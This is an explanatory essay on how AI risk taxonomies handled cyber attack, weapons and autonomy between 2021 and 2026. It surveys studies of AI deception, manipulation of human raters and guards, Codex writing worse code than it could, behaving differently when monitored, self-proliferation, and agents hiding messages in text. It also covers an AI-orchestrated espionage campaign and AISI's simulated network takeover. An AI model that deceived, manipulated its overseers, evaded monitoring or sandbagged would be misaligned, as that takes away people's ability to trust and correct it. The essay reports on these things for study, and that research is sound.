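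### Starting from capability or from literature

OpenAI tested whether Codex wrote file-encrypting code, which gave it information that it couldn't have found in a literature review in 2021. But testing only code reveals only the risks of code. Khlaaf and colleagues worried about untrained people building "complex aerospace, nuclear, or defense technologies", but they treated this as a software problem and didn't consider chemical or biological weapons. The method also requires access to the model, which OpenAI had and most academics lacked. For bias, Khlaaf and colleagues relied on published research, including "Stochastic Parrots" and the survey by Blodgett and colleagues, because a capability test can't show which stereotypes hurt people.

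The two approaches also influenced each other. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote in a footnote that DeepMind's risks from code generation derived from the Codex work. DeepMind's list could include a finding about malware because OpenAI had investigated the question. No comparable study of a language model was available to cite for chemical and biological weapons.

### Toxic molecules, and a few words on weapons

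The closest experiment used a different kind of software. In March 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They used a generative model that proposes new molecules as possible medicines and normally avoids toxic ones. For a conference on the misuse of new technology, they had it seek toxic molecules instead. Within hours it proposed tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical warfare agents. The researchers did not make any of them.

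This was not a language model. Its users needed chemical training and suitable data, and someone would still have to make any molecule it proposed. An author listing the harms of language models could therefore have left the experiment out as beyond scope. The experiment is more instructive as an example of experts overlooking a danger in their own work. Urbina and colleagues had used such models for years, but admitted that they had never considered this use until the conference invitation prompted them to.

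Before then, work on language models only mentioned such risks. Hendrycks and colleagues, citing Bostrom, expected that malicious people might eventually use machine learning to assist research on novel weapons. Elsewhere they suggested that future models might provide instructions for building bombs, but they tested neither possibility.

Earlier, in March 2021, DeepMind's *Alignment of Language Agents* warned in its discussion of harmful content that models could spread dangerous information "such as how to make weapons, or how to avoid paying taxes". The paper cited no evidence for either example. Its third author, Laura Weidinger, went on to lead the list of twenty-one risks, which kept the example of tax advice among its information hazards but dropped the one about instructions for weapons. The reason isn't known, but at least some of the people involved had clearly thought of the weapons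 example.

### Harm without a malicious user

*Alignment of Language Agents* was mainly about systems that cause harm because their designers specified the wrong thing. Zachary Kenton and his five co-authors distinguished language agents, which only produce text, from "delegate agents", which act in the physical world for a person. Most earlier safety research had dealt with delegate agents, partly because researchers thought that a system limited to speech could do little damage, a view that Kenton and his co-authors disputed.

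"Alignment of Language Agents" (2021) describes how mistakes in the training data, the training process or designers' plans for unfamiliar situations can lead to several kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. For instance, a model that learns to predict web text also learns the web's errors, though nobody wanted it to.

The definition of deception came from biology. Animals mislead each other with signals, and biologists can identify this without asking what the animal intends. On Kenton's adapted version, a system deceives a person when three conditions hold:

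1. The person registers something from the system, which may be its silence.
2. The person responds in a way that benefits the system, and that would be appropriate if some claim were true.
3. The claim is false.

"Benefit" means a better score on the objective the developers trained the system on, or on whatever other objective best explains its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. This condition separates deception from error. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a battle and gains nothing has made a mistake. If false reassurance earns a chatbot higher ratings from users, it counts as deception under this definition, whether or not anything in the program resembles an intention. The definition is useful to engineers because they can check the training objective, while nobody knows how to check a model's intentions.

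The definition of manipulation was similar but covered more means, including pressure and flattery. The authors worried most about two cases. A system that learns from human ratings might influence the people who give them, raising its score without improving its work. A more capable system might persuade the person guarding it to grant free access to the internet or control of machinery, and a program that only writes text could then gain the ability to act. The authors also recognised that anyone could give a language agent this ability more directly by connecting its output to physical devices.

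Their evidence was thin, consisting of two small laboratory cases, neither of which involved a system persuading its guard of anything. In the first, the negotiating programs that had learned to deceive also drifted into a private language that people couldn't understand, because their reward depended on successful bargaining and not on intelligible English. In the second, a summarising model eventually learned to write summaries that people disliked but that scored highly with a program trained to imitate human ratings. The paper excluded malicious use, referring readers to Brundage and colleagues, so its mention of weapons concerned accidental disclosure.

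The Codex paper also reports a test for misalignment. The paper calls a model misaligned if it gives an output the user doesn't want, even though it could tell what the user wants and could produce it. It calls a model that lacks the skill incompetent instead. For the test, the team wrote subtly buggy solutions to 30 problems, with errors such as counting one item too few. They then had Codex solve 158 problems after reading three examples, either all correct or all buggy.

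After reading the buggy examples, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, as its results after the correct ones showed. Telling it to write correct code regardless of earlier bugs helped only slightly. The gap between the two conditions grew with model size. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the training objective, since a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue bad code with more bad code.

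Two parts of the argument are open to question. The team assumed that Codex could easily learn to recognise when a user wanted correct code, but did not test this, and their definition of misalignment depends on it. The buggy examples might also have confused the model because they differed from its training data, though the team thought this unlikely because GitHub contains a lot of poor code.

Writing bad code because the surrounding code is bad is very different from pursuing a harmful plan, and the team did not expect this behaviour to do significant harm in the models of the time. They were concerned because the problem grew with model size, which suggested that improving a model's abilities would not remove it. They warned that a much more capable future model, trained to win users' approval, might write code that looked right on careful inspection but did something harmful.

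Hendrycks and colleagues worried about behaviour that developers wouldn't notice. GPT-3 had learned arithmetic without being deliberately taught it, and users had discovered abilities in other models only after release. The team asked large research groups to start "scanning models for numerous potential and as yet unobserved capabilities", and to keep updating a set of tests for dangerous ones. Such a scan looks for unexpected capabilities, which HELM's grid could not reveal.

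A system might behave dangerously only when it is not being tested. In one experiment, simulated organisms evolved to "play dead" when a monitor was checking them and behaved differently afterwards. Volkswagen built cars that cheated emissions tests. Neither case involved a language model, but both showed that selection or commercial pressure can produce such systems. Hendrycks and colleagues also listed self-preservation and power-seeking as goals that might emerge without anyone specifying them, and asked for research on detecting them.

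The paper on unsolved problems also limited its scope in a way that mirrors the taxonomies. Hendrycks and colleagues named fairness, privacy, ethics and policy as related areas and said that they strongly supported research on them, but confined their review of related work to technical safety for reasons of scope. This is a deferral in the sense used for the taxonomies, since each group of researchers knew of the other's subject and sent readers elsewhere for it.

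### Nearly 39,000 attacks

In August 2022 Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI researchers, published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, a study led by Deep Ganguli. In red teaming, people play the attacker and try to provoke harmful outputs from a model. The team collected 38,961 attacks and released them for others to analyse.

The target models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters and were of four types. The first was a plain language model, and the second was prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third used rejection sampling, which means generating several answers and keeping the best by some score. The fourth was trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers serve as the reward.

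Models of the fourth type became harder to attack as they grew, but size made no clear difference for the other types. This suggested that developers could use the fourth type's training to make larger models resist harmful requests, instead of relying only on controlling who could use them.

The study's abstract describes harmful outputs ranging from offensive language to subtler "non-violent unethical outputs", and mentions neither weapons nor malware. A trend across all attacks gives little information about rare, severe ones. If a few requests for weapons were mixed in with tens of thousands of attempts to provoke insults, a model could fail on every weapons request and its overall result would barely change. Red teamers can also find only what they think to ask about.

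### What was in print, and when

| Date | Work | Risk | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | *Alignment of Language Agents* | Autonomy; weapons in one phrase | Argument and a few laboratory cases |
| July 2021 | Chen and colleagues | Cyber attack; misalignment | Tests on Codex |
| September 2021 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Cyber attack, weapons and autonomy | Argument and examples from other fields |
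| March 2022 | Urbina and colleagues | Chemical weapons | An experiment with a drug-discovery model |
| July 2022 | Khlaaf and colleagues | Cyber attack; software for weapons | Capability tests and a ranking of hazards |
| August 2022 | *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* | Harmful outputs in general | 38,961 attacks on models |

"Stochastic Parrots" came out in the same month as *Alignment of Language Agents* and before everything else in the table, so it could not have drawn on any of this work. The Stanford group published its report in August 2021, a month after the Codex paper, and had another chance to draw on this work when it revised the report in July 2022.

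DeepMind's team stopped work on its longer list in the summer of 2021, before Hendrycks and colleagues published *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. But the team used later evidence for the shorter version, including a propaganda study from December 2021, and the security and weapons passages of *Unsolved Problems* were available by that month. The toxic molecule experiment appeared three months before the conference, which may have been too late to change the text. Shelby and colleagues published the first version of their review in October 2022, and HELM followed in November, after all six works had appeared.

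## How taxonomies after 2022 reordered the same risks

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to attack it that month. Of the more than fifty who took part, some specialised in fairness, disinformation, law or education, and others in chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk or cybersecurity. In March 2023 the company reported the findings in a system card, a document that describes a system's dangers and what its developer has done about them. The card, part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), has separate entries for weapons, cyber attack and autonomous behaviour.

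### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI listed twelve risks, in this order:

1. Hallucinations, meaning false statements that the model invents
2. Harmful content
3. Harms of representation, allocation and quality of service
4. Disinformation and influence operations
5. Proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons
6. Privacy
7. Cybersecurity
8. Potential for risky emergent behaviours
9. Interactions with other systems
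10. Economic impacts
11. Acceleration, meaning a faster and less careful race between developers
12. Overreliance

Most of OpenAI's twelve risks were familiar from the earlier lists. The third entry uses the same terms as three of the five categories in the review by Shelby and colleagues. Environmental harm, the first subject in "Stochastic Parrots", isn't among the twelve. OpenAI said these were only some of the risks it had explored and not an optimal taxonomy, so a subject may be missing only because nobody tested it.

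OpenAI chose the areas based partly on risks that researchers had already observed in language models and partly on users' growing interests. It admitted that most of its experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured the concerns of universities and AI companies.

For weapons, the experts roughly measured uplift by putting the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate.

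OpenAI concluded that the information would be most useful to people without scientific training. The experiment supports this only indirectly, since the people asking the questions were experts who could recognise a bad answer. The weapons section doesn't give the number of questions or testers. The experts found that GPT-4 became vaguer and less accurate when they asked for multi-step instructions, and they couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI added that anyone building such a weapon would still need materials and equipment that are hard to obtain.

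The cybersecurity results were weaker. Outside specialists found that GPT-4 could explain flaws in software if the code was short enough for it to read at once, but it was poor at writing programs that exploited them and less effective than existing tools at finding new flaws. It wrote realistic phishing messages when the specialists supplied background on a target.

Under "risky emergent behaviours", OpenAI discussed systems that make long-term plans, acquire power and resources, and pursue goals that nobody had concretely specified. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably couldn't yet. OpenAI called this risk speculative. DeepMind's team had made a similar judgement about autonomy in 2021, but had referred readers to other literature instead of testing for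 it.

### Starting from dangerous capabilities

Two months later Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed making such tests a routine part of development. They came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities and policy institutes. Their examples of dangerous capabilities were offensive cyber skills and strong manipulation skills.

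Shevlane and colleagues recommended two kinds of test. A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something harmful, such as breaking into a computer system. An alignment evaluation measures whether the model tends to use its abilities for harm. A criminal could still misuse a model that can write an attack but shows no tendency to launch one, so good alignment results don't make up for bad capability results. They wanted developers to use the results when deciding whether to continue training a model, whether to release it and how well to protect it from theft.

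Several of the abilities they discussed would make a system hard to control. Situational awareness is the ability to recognise when people are monitoring, training or using the system. Self-proliferation combines escaping from a restricted environment, earning money, obtaining servers and copying the system's own software and parameters. They expected the highest risks to come from combinations of abilities. A model that could copy itself would be harder to stop if it could also deceive people.

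This approach is close to the hazard analysis that Khlaaf and colleagues applied to Codex, but it covers dangers well beyond code. It leaves out bias, privacy and energy use, which is reasonable for a paper on extreme risks. A company that used it as its only list of harms would miss most of what DeepMind catalogued in 2022.

### DeepMind's own revision

In October 2023 Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at DeepMind published a new version of the company's list in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, extending it to systems that produce images, audio and video. They presented it as a synthesis of existing taxonomies, made to sort safety tests by the harm each one addressed. Nahema Marchal worked on both this paper and the earlier one about extreme risks.

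The new list kept the number of areas at six but changed most of their names.

| Area in 2022 | Area in 2023 | Definition in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Representation and toxicity | Misrepresenting groups, or producing toxic or hateful content |
| Information hazards | Information and safety | Leaking, generating or inferring private, sensitive or hazardous information |
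| Misinformation harms | Misinformation | Spreading inaccurate or misleading information that causes false beliefs |
| Malicious uses | Malicious use | Making harmful activity cheaper and easier, with fraud and weapons as examples |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human autonomy and integrity | Compromising human agency, or circumventing meaningful human control |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental | Worsening inequality, or damaging jobs, innovation or the environment |

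DeepMind's team had cut weapons from the malware entry in 2022, but they later returned as one of two examples of malicious use. Adding "hazardous" to the definition of information harms allowed the category to include a correct recipe for a nerve agent and brought it closer to Bostrom's original idea.

Loss of control entered the list in half a sentence, in an area that also covers threats to people's agency. The example for the area is a chatbot that wins a person's trust and uses it to nudge them into unsafe behaviour, which is much closer to the 2022 entry on manipulation than to a program that copies itself to other computers. The overview table therefore includes autonomy risk but explains little about it.

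The team also replaced "observed" and "anticipated" with "established" and "emerging". Established risks have observed instances of harm, and emerging risks are those that people anticipate from the "foreseeable capabilities" of AI systems. The new wording leaves more room for future dangers than the 2021 scope rules did, though "foreseeable" is as hard to define as "step change" was.

The larger novelty was a scheme of three layers for testing:

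- **Capability** tests examine the system by itself, for instance how often it states falsehoods.
- **Human interaction** tests examine what happens when people use it, such as whether they believe the falsehoods.
- **Systemic impact** tests examine effects on society, the economy or the environment, such as lower trust in the news.

Weidinger and colleagues argued that capability tests are essential but can't establish whether a system is safe, because harm depends on who uses it and for what. The argument applies to weapons as well as to misinformation. A capability test can show whether a model gives correct instructions, but only a study of people can show whether beginners get further with the model than without it. OpenAI's comparison with search engines was a small step towards such a study.

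The team then collected every safety test of generative AI that its members and reviewers knew of and sorted the tests by area and layer. Of these, 83 concerned representation, and 17 per cent of those covered the association of occupations with men or women. About three quarters of all tests examined text. Tests of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. The team found tests especially scarce in three areas: information and safety, human autonomy and integrity, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Hazardous information now belonged to the first area and loss of control to the second, so both risks were in areas with few tests. The survey covered only what one group knew of in October 2023, and it left out tests that nobody had yet applied to a generative system.

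### Coding other people's risks against the 2022 list

In *The AI risk repository*, Peter Slattery and colleagues came closest to testing whether DeepMind's 2022 list covered the dangers that other people worried about. They extracted individual risks from many published lists and tried to place each one in a DeepMind category. When risks didn't fit, they looked for common themes and changed the categories, repeating this until every relevant risk had a place.

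One researcher began by sorting 100 risks into an existing taxonomy. The most common risks that did not fit concerned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, and weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Others concerned competition between developers and the failure of governments and companies to manage the technology. The team added a seventh area for system safety, and new entries in other areas for attacks on AI systems, race dynamics and governance failure.

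Cyber attack and weapons were easier to fit in. The second draft changed the 2022 list's malware entry to one on using AI for cyber attacks, weapon development or mass harm, and kept it under malicious use. Lethal autonomous weapons briefly had their own entry under system safety, then moved into the description of that malicious use entry, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives.

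After coding another 100 risks, the team added an entry for the welfare and rights of AI systems. After coding the remaining 577, it split the entry on AI pursuing its own goals in two. One part covers the behaviour, such as a system seeking power against its designers' wishes. The other covers dangerous capabilities, such as deception and self-proliferation, which may cause harm through a malicious user, a misaligned system or a simple failure. Shevlane and colleagues had already divided their tests into two kinds in nearly the same way.

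The exercise shows that the 2022 list had no category for autonomy, while its malicious use category could cover weapons once the compilers had widened one of its entries. The test isn't strict, because a single reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary, and nobody outside the team has checked whether other people would code the risks the same way. The compilers also acknowledge that starting from an existing framework shaped how they viewed the risks. If they had started from a list of dangerous capabilities, discrimination might have been the risk that didn't fit.

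In *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues found the same gap when they collected the risks that developers describe in model cards, the short documents that accompany published models. They had GPT-4o sort these risks into DeepMind's 2023 areas. More than 62 per cent ended up under representation and toxicity, partly because the list had no area for ordinary technical failures. With the repository's seven areas, the share under discrimination and toxicity fell to 44 per cent.

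### The newest edition of the repository

The March 2026 edition of *The AI risk repository* contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The compilers could code 72 of the documents by subject. This table gives the share of documents that mention each area and the area's share of all the risks.

| Area | Documents | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | 26% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 77% | 19% |
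| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | 16% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 14% |
| Privacy and security | 67% | 13% |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | 7% |
| Misinformation | 47% | 5% |

The area missing from DeepMind's 2022 list is now the largest, but autonomy accounts for less than half of it. Entries on systems pursuing their own goals and on dangerous capabilities together make up 12 per cent of all risks. Most of the rest of the area concerns systems that don't work well or that nobody can explain.

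The repository divides the seven areas into 24 entries. Cyber attack, weapons and mass harm appear in 60 per cent of the documents, unfair discrimination in 63 per cent, and environmental harm in 38 per cent.

These figures suggest that weapons and cyber attack have become standard items, but they were nearly as common in the earlier documents. Of the 16 coded documents dated 2022 or earlier, 9 (56 per cent) mentioned cyber attack, weapons or mass harm, compared with 34 of the 56 later ones (61 per cent). The share that mentioned AI pursuing its own goals fell from 69 per cent (11 of 16) to 43 per cent (24 of 56). Many of the older documents dealt with AI in general or with hypothetical machines of human ability, and this worry had a long history in both subjects. DeepMind's two lists, which dealt with language models, were among the five early documents that didn't mention it.

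The counts also give every mention equal weight. The 2022 DeepMind list's two sentences about malware count as much as Shevlane and colleagues' paper, which is largely about such dangers. The change after 2022 is therefore easier to see in how much space a document gives a risk, and in whether anybody tests for it, than in whether the risk appears.

The edition's newest entry, multi-agent risks, extends the subject of autonomy to interactions between AI systems. Even systems that are safe individually may get in each other's way despite sharing a goal, compete harmfully over resources, or cooperate when people don't want them to, for example by hiding messages in ordinary text. Only five of the documents cover these risks, all of them from 2024 or later.

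### Government lists

The repository's coding also lets readers compare official lists, which cover the same dangers in rather different proportions. In 2023 the British government published *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, which uses "frontier" to mean the most capable general systems. In July 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1). The same year, a Chinese standards body, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, issued an *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, is a useful comparison, though it isn't a government list.

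| Document | Unfair discrimination | Privacy | Environment | Cyber attack, weapons, mass harm | AI pursuing its own goals | Dangerous capabilities | Entries covered, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's list, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 13 |
| Shevlane and colleagues, 2023 | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 15 |
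| British government, 2023 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 8 |
| NIST, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 10 |
| Committee 260, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 15 |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |

Every document in the table covers cyber attack, weapons or mass harm, and three of the seven include environmental harm. NIST's list is the closest to DeepMind's 2022 version. It keeps bias, privacy, misinformation and environmental cost, adds a full entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and has nothing that the compilers coded as autonomy. The weapons entry comes first only because NIST listed its twelve risks alphabetically and the entry's name begins with "CBRN".

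The European Union went further and gave some risks a different legal weight from others. Its AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. Companies can demonstrate that they comply by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025. The code names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
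- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

For other dangers, including those to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, a company must look for possible systemic risks but decides for itself which ones its model poses. Whether it assesses discrimination therefore depends on that decision. DeepMind's 2022 list had the opposite priorities.

### What company frameworks leave out

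The code also requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that describes how they manage such risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. These frameworks now determine much of what developers formally promise to check. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, following a 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

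In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the framework of the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

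The frameworks concern catastrophic risks, so stereotypes, unequal service and job quality are mostly outside their purpose. Stelling and colleagues also found two gaps in how the frameworks handle catastrophic risks. Companies tended to prepare for categories fixed in advance, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber attack, and most scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Their measures against loss of control were also badly underdeveloped, and the frameworks usually described a direction for research where they should have named a safeguard.

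The neglect of unknown risks resembles the weakness of the literature reviews behind the earlier lists. A company with three or four fixed categories will mostly find dangers in those categories. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues asked for scans that would reveal unexpected abilities, but by this measure few companies had promised them by 2025.

The scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Their criteria adapt a scheme that SaferAI researchers proposed earlier that year, so a company with a different but sensible approach could lose marks. They acknowledged that low scores might be natural in such a young field. Still, a framework that combined the best practice of all twelve companies would score 54 per cent, which suggests that the criteria aren't impossibly strict.

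### Lists that kept the sociotechnical frame

Other researchers continued to organise harms around people and institutions. Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2, was the first author of *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023). In the repository, it has nine of the 24 entries, including discrimination, privacy, inequality and environmental harm, but none on malicious use or system safety.

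In the same year Leon Derczynski and colleagues introduced Risk Cards. Each card defines one risk of language models, classifies it and gives examples of the harm. They took their starter set from the scholarly literature and sorted it using DeepMind's 2021 list and the taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. Risk Cards changed the format more than the contents. A developer could pick the cards relevant to a product without working through a whole taxonomy.

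*A collaborative, human-centred taxonomy of AI, algorithmic, and automation harms* (Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) was meant to be understandable to the general public and had categories for physical and psychological harm. By the repository's coding, it includes cyber attack or weapons, but nothing on systems that pursue their own goals. The sociotechnical lists covered hostile people using AI tools, but were slower to include hostile behaviour by the tools themselves.

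Rao and colleagues examined whether model developers, researchers and newspapers agree about what goes wrong. In July 2024 they downloaded 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96 per cent of those sections were exact copies of others. About 85 per cent contained nothing substantive, mostly because the developer had left the standard template unfilled. The remaining cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks.

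They compared these mentions with the 967 risks in an earlier edition of the repository and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports about AI failures. They sorted all three sets into the repository's seven areas. The figures below are shares of the total for five of those areas.

| Area | Developers | Researchers | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
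| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Discrimination made up 44 per cent of all mentions in the developers' cards and technical failure 37 per cent, while together they accounted for about half of the incidents. Rao and colleagues concluded that developers and researchers both underestimated malicious use and misinformation.

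In counts from January 2025, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15 per cent of all incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns another 7 per cent. Together these were nearly all the incidents of malicious use, so very few involved cyber attacks or weapons. Incidents of AI pursuing its own goals came to less than 1 per cent, as did developers' mentions of it. The malicious uses that reached the news were mostly deception and propaganda, which the 2021 and 2022 lists had described at length.

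These counts don't measure how much each risk matters. The database depends on what journalists report, and Rao and colleagues pointed out that slow changes to jobs or the environment seldom make news as incidents. Each case also counts once, however many people it hurts, so a scam that cost one family its savings counts the same as a disaster that killed thousands. The figures for developers include copied risk sections, so a warning about bias that thousands of people pasted from a popular model's card counts thousands of times, even if few of them thought about it.

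## What had happened to each risk by 2026

DeepMind's 2021 rule is a better guide to what had happened by late 2026 than the looser 2022 rule. The 2021 rule called a risk "observed" only once it had appeared in the real world, while the 2022 rule also accepted a successful demonstration, which doesn't show that anyone suffered harm. If a risk meets only the 2022 rule, it makes sense to keep the label "anticipated" and add that researchers have produced the effect in experiments.

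### Cyber attack

OpenAI concluded in 2021 that Codex did little to help people write malware, and DeepMind listed cyber attack as an anticipated risk in both versions of its taxonomy. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a programming tool built on Anthropic's model Claude, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the break-ins succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently.

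These details come from Anthropic, which sells the model and benefits from appearing both powerful and vigilant. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, because a model's share of the work is different from its share of the important decisions. Choosing the targets, for example, takes little time, but the whole operation depends on it. Even so, the campaign satisfies the 2021 rule, because real organisations lost control of their systems to attackers who relied on a language model.

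The campaign also weakens the Stanford report's argument that withholding a model wouldn't stop groups capable of cyberwarfare. The state-backed group used a model from Anthropic, an American company, instead of building its own, which gave Anthropic a chance to notice the attack and close the accounts. Anthropic didn't prevent every break-in, but controlling access achieved more against the group than you would expect from the report's argument.

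Later misuse seems to have been widespread, though the evidence is thin. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware, has an entry on the campaign that also lists a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse and tags it with 37 numbered groups. It is unclear from the tags how many of these groups were hackers rather than, for instance, fraudsters.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to measure how much of a cyber attack a model can complete by itself. It built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from initial exploration to full takeover, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 on average. The next best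 model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview also solved 73 per cent of a separate set of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in May that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version finished it in 3 of 10, but with only ten attempts each, the difference could easily be luck. The true success rate could be from about 7 to 65 per cent for the earlier version and from about 26 to 88 per cent for the later one.

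The progress since Codex is too large to be luck. Codex's success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each extra instruction in a chain. If AISI's 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96 per cent chance of success at each one to finish 3 attempts in 10, since 0.963 to the power of 32 is about 0.3. The comparison is rough, because AISI's steps are a different kind of task and Mythos Preview could retry a failed step.

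AISI's simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Staff had told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, but could not tell how it would do against well-defended ones. The model failed to complete another simulation, of an industrial control system, though it got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part.

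DeepMind's team had expected larger models to write simple working programs with less and less human correction, and within five years they did. The team had also worried about polymorphic malware, which doesn't appear in the published outline of the campaign or in AISI's tests. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned in 2021 that cheap automated attacks might give attackers a lasting advantage. Nobody can judge that yet, because AISI's simulations didn't include defenders and the institute expects the same abilities to improve defence.

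### Autonomy

DeepMind's team had left autonomy to other literature because it thought the necessary abilities were several years away. The most widely used measure of those abilities comes from METR, a non-profit that began as the Alignment Research Center's testing team, which had examined GPT-4. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can handle by how long a skilled person needs to do them.

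As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the chance of success is roughly

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is called the 50 per cent time horizon. A person who wants 80 per cent reliability has to accept shorter tasks. With β equal to 1, the 80 per cent horizon would be a quarter of *h*.

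In January, METR (2026) published a table that put the horizon of GPT-4 at about three and a half minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released at the end of 2025, at 320 minutes. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

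The reason for the warning is that only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or longer. Once a model solves most of them, the point where the curve crosses 50 per cent lies near or beyond the longest tasks, and small choices in the analysis can shift it by hours.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the time horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model can therefore get from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so a steady rise on the chart does not necessarily mean a steady rate of progress.

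People also misread what a horizon means. It measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and a model usually finishes much faster. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance at every two-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Results also vary by subject. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet could manage only about two minutes of making coffee in the real world.

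OpenAI's own work gives a lower figure than METR's tests for the length of task that models can finish half the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimated how often agents (models connected to tools, which work through a task step by step) finished its researchers' tasks alone. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The length at which agents succeeded half the time in October was therefore around two to four hours, or slightly less, compared with METR's 16 hours or more for a model it had tested in the spring. Even apparently finished work could contain mistakes that took people a lot of time to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

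In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argued that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and that forecasts built on them greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. METR accepts part of this. Its tasks are self-contained, and it found that agents did worse on messier ones and when people judged the work as a whole. But OpenAI's success rate at the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, so the dispute is mainly about how capable agents are and how fast they are improving.

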